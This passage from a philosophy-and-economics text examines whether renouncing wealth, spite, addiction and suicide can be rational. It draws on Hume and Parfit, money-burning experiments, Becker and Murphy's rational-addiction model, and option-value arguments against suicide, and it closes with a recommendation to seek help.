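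### Renouncing wealth

Suppose Ana wants to be poor for religious reasons. If she expects a reward in heaven, poverty is a means, and Hume would ask only whether her belief is true. If she values poverty for its own sake, Hume has no criticism of her. Someone who believes in objective goods will ask what is worth wanting about poverty. Ana can answer that it brings freedom from worry, time for prayer and a life shared with the poor, so this view also allows her to give up her money.

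Suppose a woman who wants to be poor destroys her money when she could have given it to a hospital. Either act would leave her equally poor. If she doesn't care what happens to the money, a Humean has no objection, but someone who believes in objective goods will say that she has wasted it. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius tells two stories about the philosopher Crates that illustrate the difference. In one, Crates takes a friend's advice and throws his money into the sea. In the other, he leaves it with a banker, who is to give it to his sons if they turn out to be ordinary men, and to the people if they become philosophers and so don't need it.

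Ana may also lose her faith and want the money back. Nagel accepts that she could give her later values no weight now if she is sure enough that they will be worthless. Parfit goes further, and thinks it would be irrational to give equal weight to ideals she now finds contemptible. But neither argument justifies ignoring later needs that don't depend on her ideals, such as keeping her house warm.

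### Spite and the joy of destruction

Now suppose Ana destroys the key so that her brother can't inherit the money. Hume observes that people who have been injured often want whoever injured them to suffer, regardless of any pleasure or advantage to themselves. He considers this a basic passion, no more contrary to reason than kindness. Parfit's view is less definite. Her brother's loss may not be worth wanting, but Parfit also says that having no concern for others can be deplorable without being irrational. We can condemn Ana's spite as cruel without settling whether it is also irrational.

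People pay to destroy other people's money, at least in laboratories. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 people into groups of four, separated by screens. Everyone first earned money by betting. Two members of each group, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, received larger stakes and an extra gift. They ended up with about 11 pounds each, and the others with about 6. Each person could then pay 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence for each pound of the others' money they destroyed. The decisions were anonymous, nobody could gain money by destroying, and the groups did not play again.

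Even so, 62.5 per cent destroyed some of the others' money, and the average participant lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings. People tended to destroy the most from whoever was richest. Those who had not received the gift destroyed more of the money others had been given than of the money others had won by betting. Very few people burned their own money, and most who did seemed to have misunderstood the instructions, so the experiment gives no evidence that people commonly want to be poorer themselves.

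The price had no clear effect on whether people destroyed anything, though they destroyed less at the highest price. Zizzo and Oswald regard this as a problem for models of rational choice, which predict that fewer people will buy something as its price rises. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed others' earnings in about 30 per cent of cases. In a separate analysis of 51 studies of games like this one, destruction was less common when it cost something, as those models predict. Ana's spite would be unusually expensive, because she would lose 10,000 dollars to deprive her brother of the same amount. Per dollar destroyed, that is four times the highest price that Zizzo and Oswald charged.

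These results don't prove that people enjoy causing harm, because they may dislike inequality or expect others to harm them. Economists designed the joy-of-destruction game to separate these motives. Two strangers start with equal amounts, or amounts that are equal on average, and each can destroy some of the other's money for no material gain. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review these experiments and propose a utility function that we can simplify as

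U = m + s + αd + βx + rd

The term m is the money a player has left, and s is how she feels about the gap between her money and the other player's. The number d is 1 if she destroys and 0 if she doesn't, and x is the amount she destroys. α measures the pleasure of destroying at all, β the pleasure of each further unit of damage, and r the wish to retaliate for harm the other player has done or may do. With so many terms, the formula could explain any single act, so the charge of emptiness applies again. But an experimenter can remove one motive at a time and see whether the destruction stops.

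In the first such experiment, in 2009, Abbink and Sadrieh let players destroy each other's money at no cost to themselves. When victims could tell who was responsible, players destroyed money 8.5 per cent of the time. When a random draw might also have destroyed it, so that victims couldn't be sure whom to blame, the rate rose to nearly 40 per cent. If only one player can destroy money, she can't be acting out of fear that the other will destroy hers. Jeon and Mago report that under this condition destruction almost disappeared in two studies, but still occurred 11 and 15.5 per cent of the time in two others. They conclude that some people destroy because they enjoy doing harm and others because they expect to be harmed, and that circumstances such as scarcity or hostility between groups make both more likely.

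Researchers dispute how many people belong to the first group. Sanjaya's *Antisocial behavior in experiments* (2023) reviewed 46 studies and named pure spite and reducing inequality as the two main motives. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová's *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite* (2025) found very little spite among 300 Czech and Slovak students. Each student could destroy half of a partner's money at no cost. They made this choice once without knowing what the partner would do, once for each choice the partner might have made, and once when the partner was richer but could do nothing.

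| Type | When the student destroys | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Never | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Only if the partner does | 45% |
| Inequality-averse | If the partner does, or if an inactive partner is richer | 6% |
| Spiteful | Always | 1.7% |

The remaining 2 per cent chose inconsistently. Only 8.6 per cent of the students destroyed anything in the ordinary version of the game, and fewer than a fifth of those were spiteful. Staněk and colleagues also did not find more destruction when a random draw could hide it, although their experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected the earlier effect. They count wanting to come out ahead as spite, so even the 1.7 per cent may include people who took no pleasure in the harm itself. Pure spite seems to exist, but we should usually suspect another motive first.

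### Rational addiction

Some people accept lasting harm without wanting it, because it comes with something they do want. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, apply this idea to drugs, alcohol and tobacco. In their model, past use builds up a stock S, which fades at a rate δ as new use c adds to it:

S(next year) = (1 − δ) × S(this year) + c(this year)

In a harmful addiction, a larger stock of past consumption makes the person worse off, but it also makes each further dose worth more to her compared with going without. She knows this and chooses the path that gives her the greatest utility over her whole life.

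Suppose Ana has never been a drinker and has a year's supply of whisky in her safe. Drinking it would be worth 4 units to her. If she drinks this year, she will have a habit next year. Drinking will then be worth only 2, but going without will be worth −5, so the habit raises her gain from drinking rather than going without from 4 to 7. Next year she will have to buy her whisky for 5 units.

- Drinking this year: 4 now, then 2 − 5 = −3 next year, for a total of 1
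- Leaving the whisky: 0 now and 0 next year, since whisky worth 4 would not be worth buying at 5

She drinks, knowing that she will be worse off next year. If the government now announces a tax that will raise next year's price to 6.5, drinking this year would give her 4 + 2 − 6.5 = −0.5 in total, so she does not drink, even though this year's whisky is still free. Becker and Murphy's distinctive prediction is that expected future prices affect present use. People who ignored the future would not respond to a tax that had not yet started.

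In 1994, Becker, Grossman and Murphy tested the prediction on cigarette sales in American states. They found that smoking responded to future prices, and estimated that a permanent 10 per cent price rise would reduce it by 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run. But Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction*, applied the same kind of test to milk, eggs and oranges and found that they looked addictive too. Sales of many products change slowly from year to year, and in aggregate data this can produce a false finding of addiction with foresight.

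Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, used better evidence and found that smoking fell after states passed a tax rise but before it took effect. This suggests that smokers do look ahead. It doesn't show that their preferences are consistent over time, because a present-biased smoker who foresees her own behaviour would also respond to future prices. But only the present-biased smoker has a reason to restrict her future choices. In Becker and Murphy's model, Ana has no reason to destroy the key to the whisky, since she will drink only if that is her best plan. That model doesn't easily explain why the Philippine smokers staked their savings on giving up.

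### The option value of staying alive

Economists have applied similar reasoning to suicide. In *An Economic Theory of Suicide* (1974), Hamermesh and Soss assume that a person compares the expected utility of the rest of his life, discounting later years, with a fixed threshold that depends on how strongly he wants to live. In the model, he ends his life if the utility falls to that threshold. They used the model to predict how suicide rates vary with age and income, and found some support in the data. But a pattern across a population doesn't show that individuals reason this way, or that they would be right to.

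Dixit and Pindyck argue that the model isn't rational enough because it leaves out the option value of staying alive, whereas many people object that it treats a desperate act as too rational. Death is irreversible and the future is uncertain, so a person who stays alive can still benefit from any change for the better, including changes that nobody can foresee. Expecting life to get worse on average is therefore not a sufficient reason to end it, provided there is some chance of improvement. They add that people who take their own lives often assume that a bleak present will continue unchanged, and suggest that religious and social prohibitions help to correct this mistake.

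People in great distress are poor judges of what their lives will be like later. Depression makes the future look hopeless, and it often lifts with time and treatment. Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. Even on Hume's undemanding view of rationality, we can criticize a wish that rests on a false belief, and the belief that nothing can improve is very often false. Anyone having thoughts of suicide should talk to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust, and need not wait until they feel hopeful.
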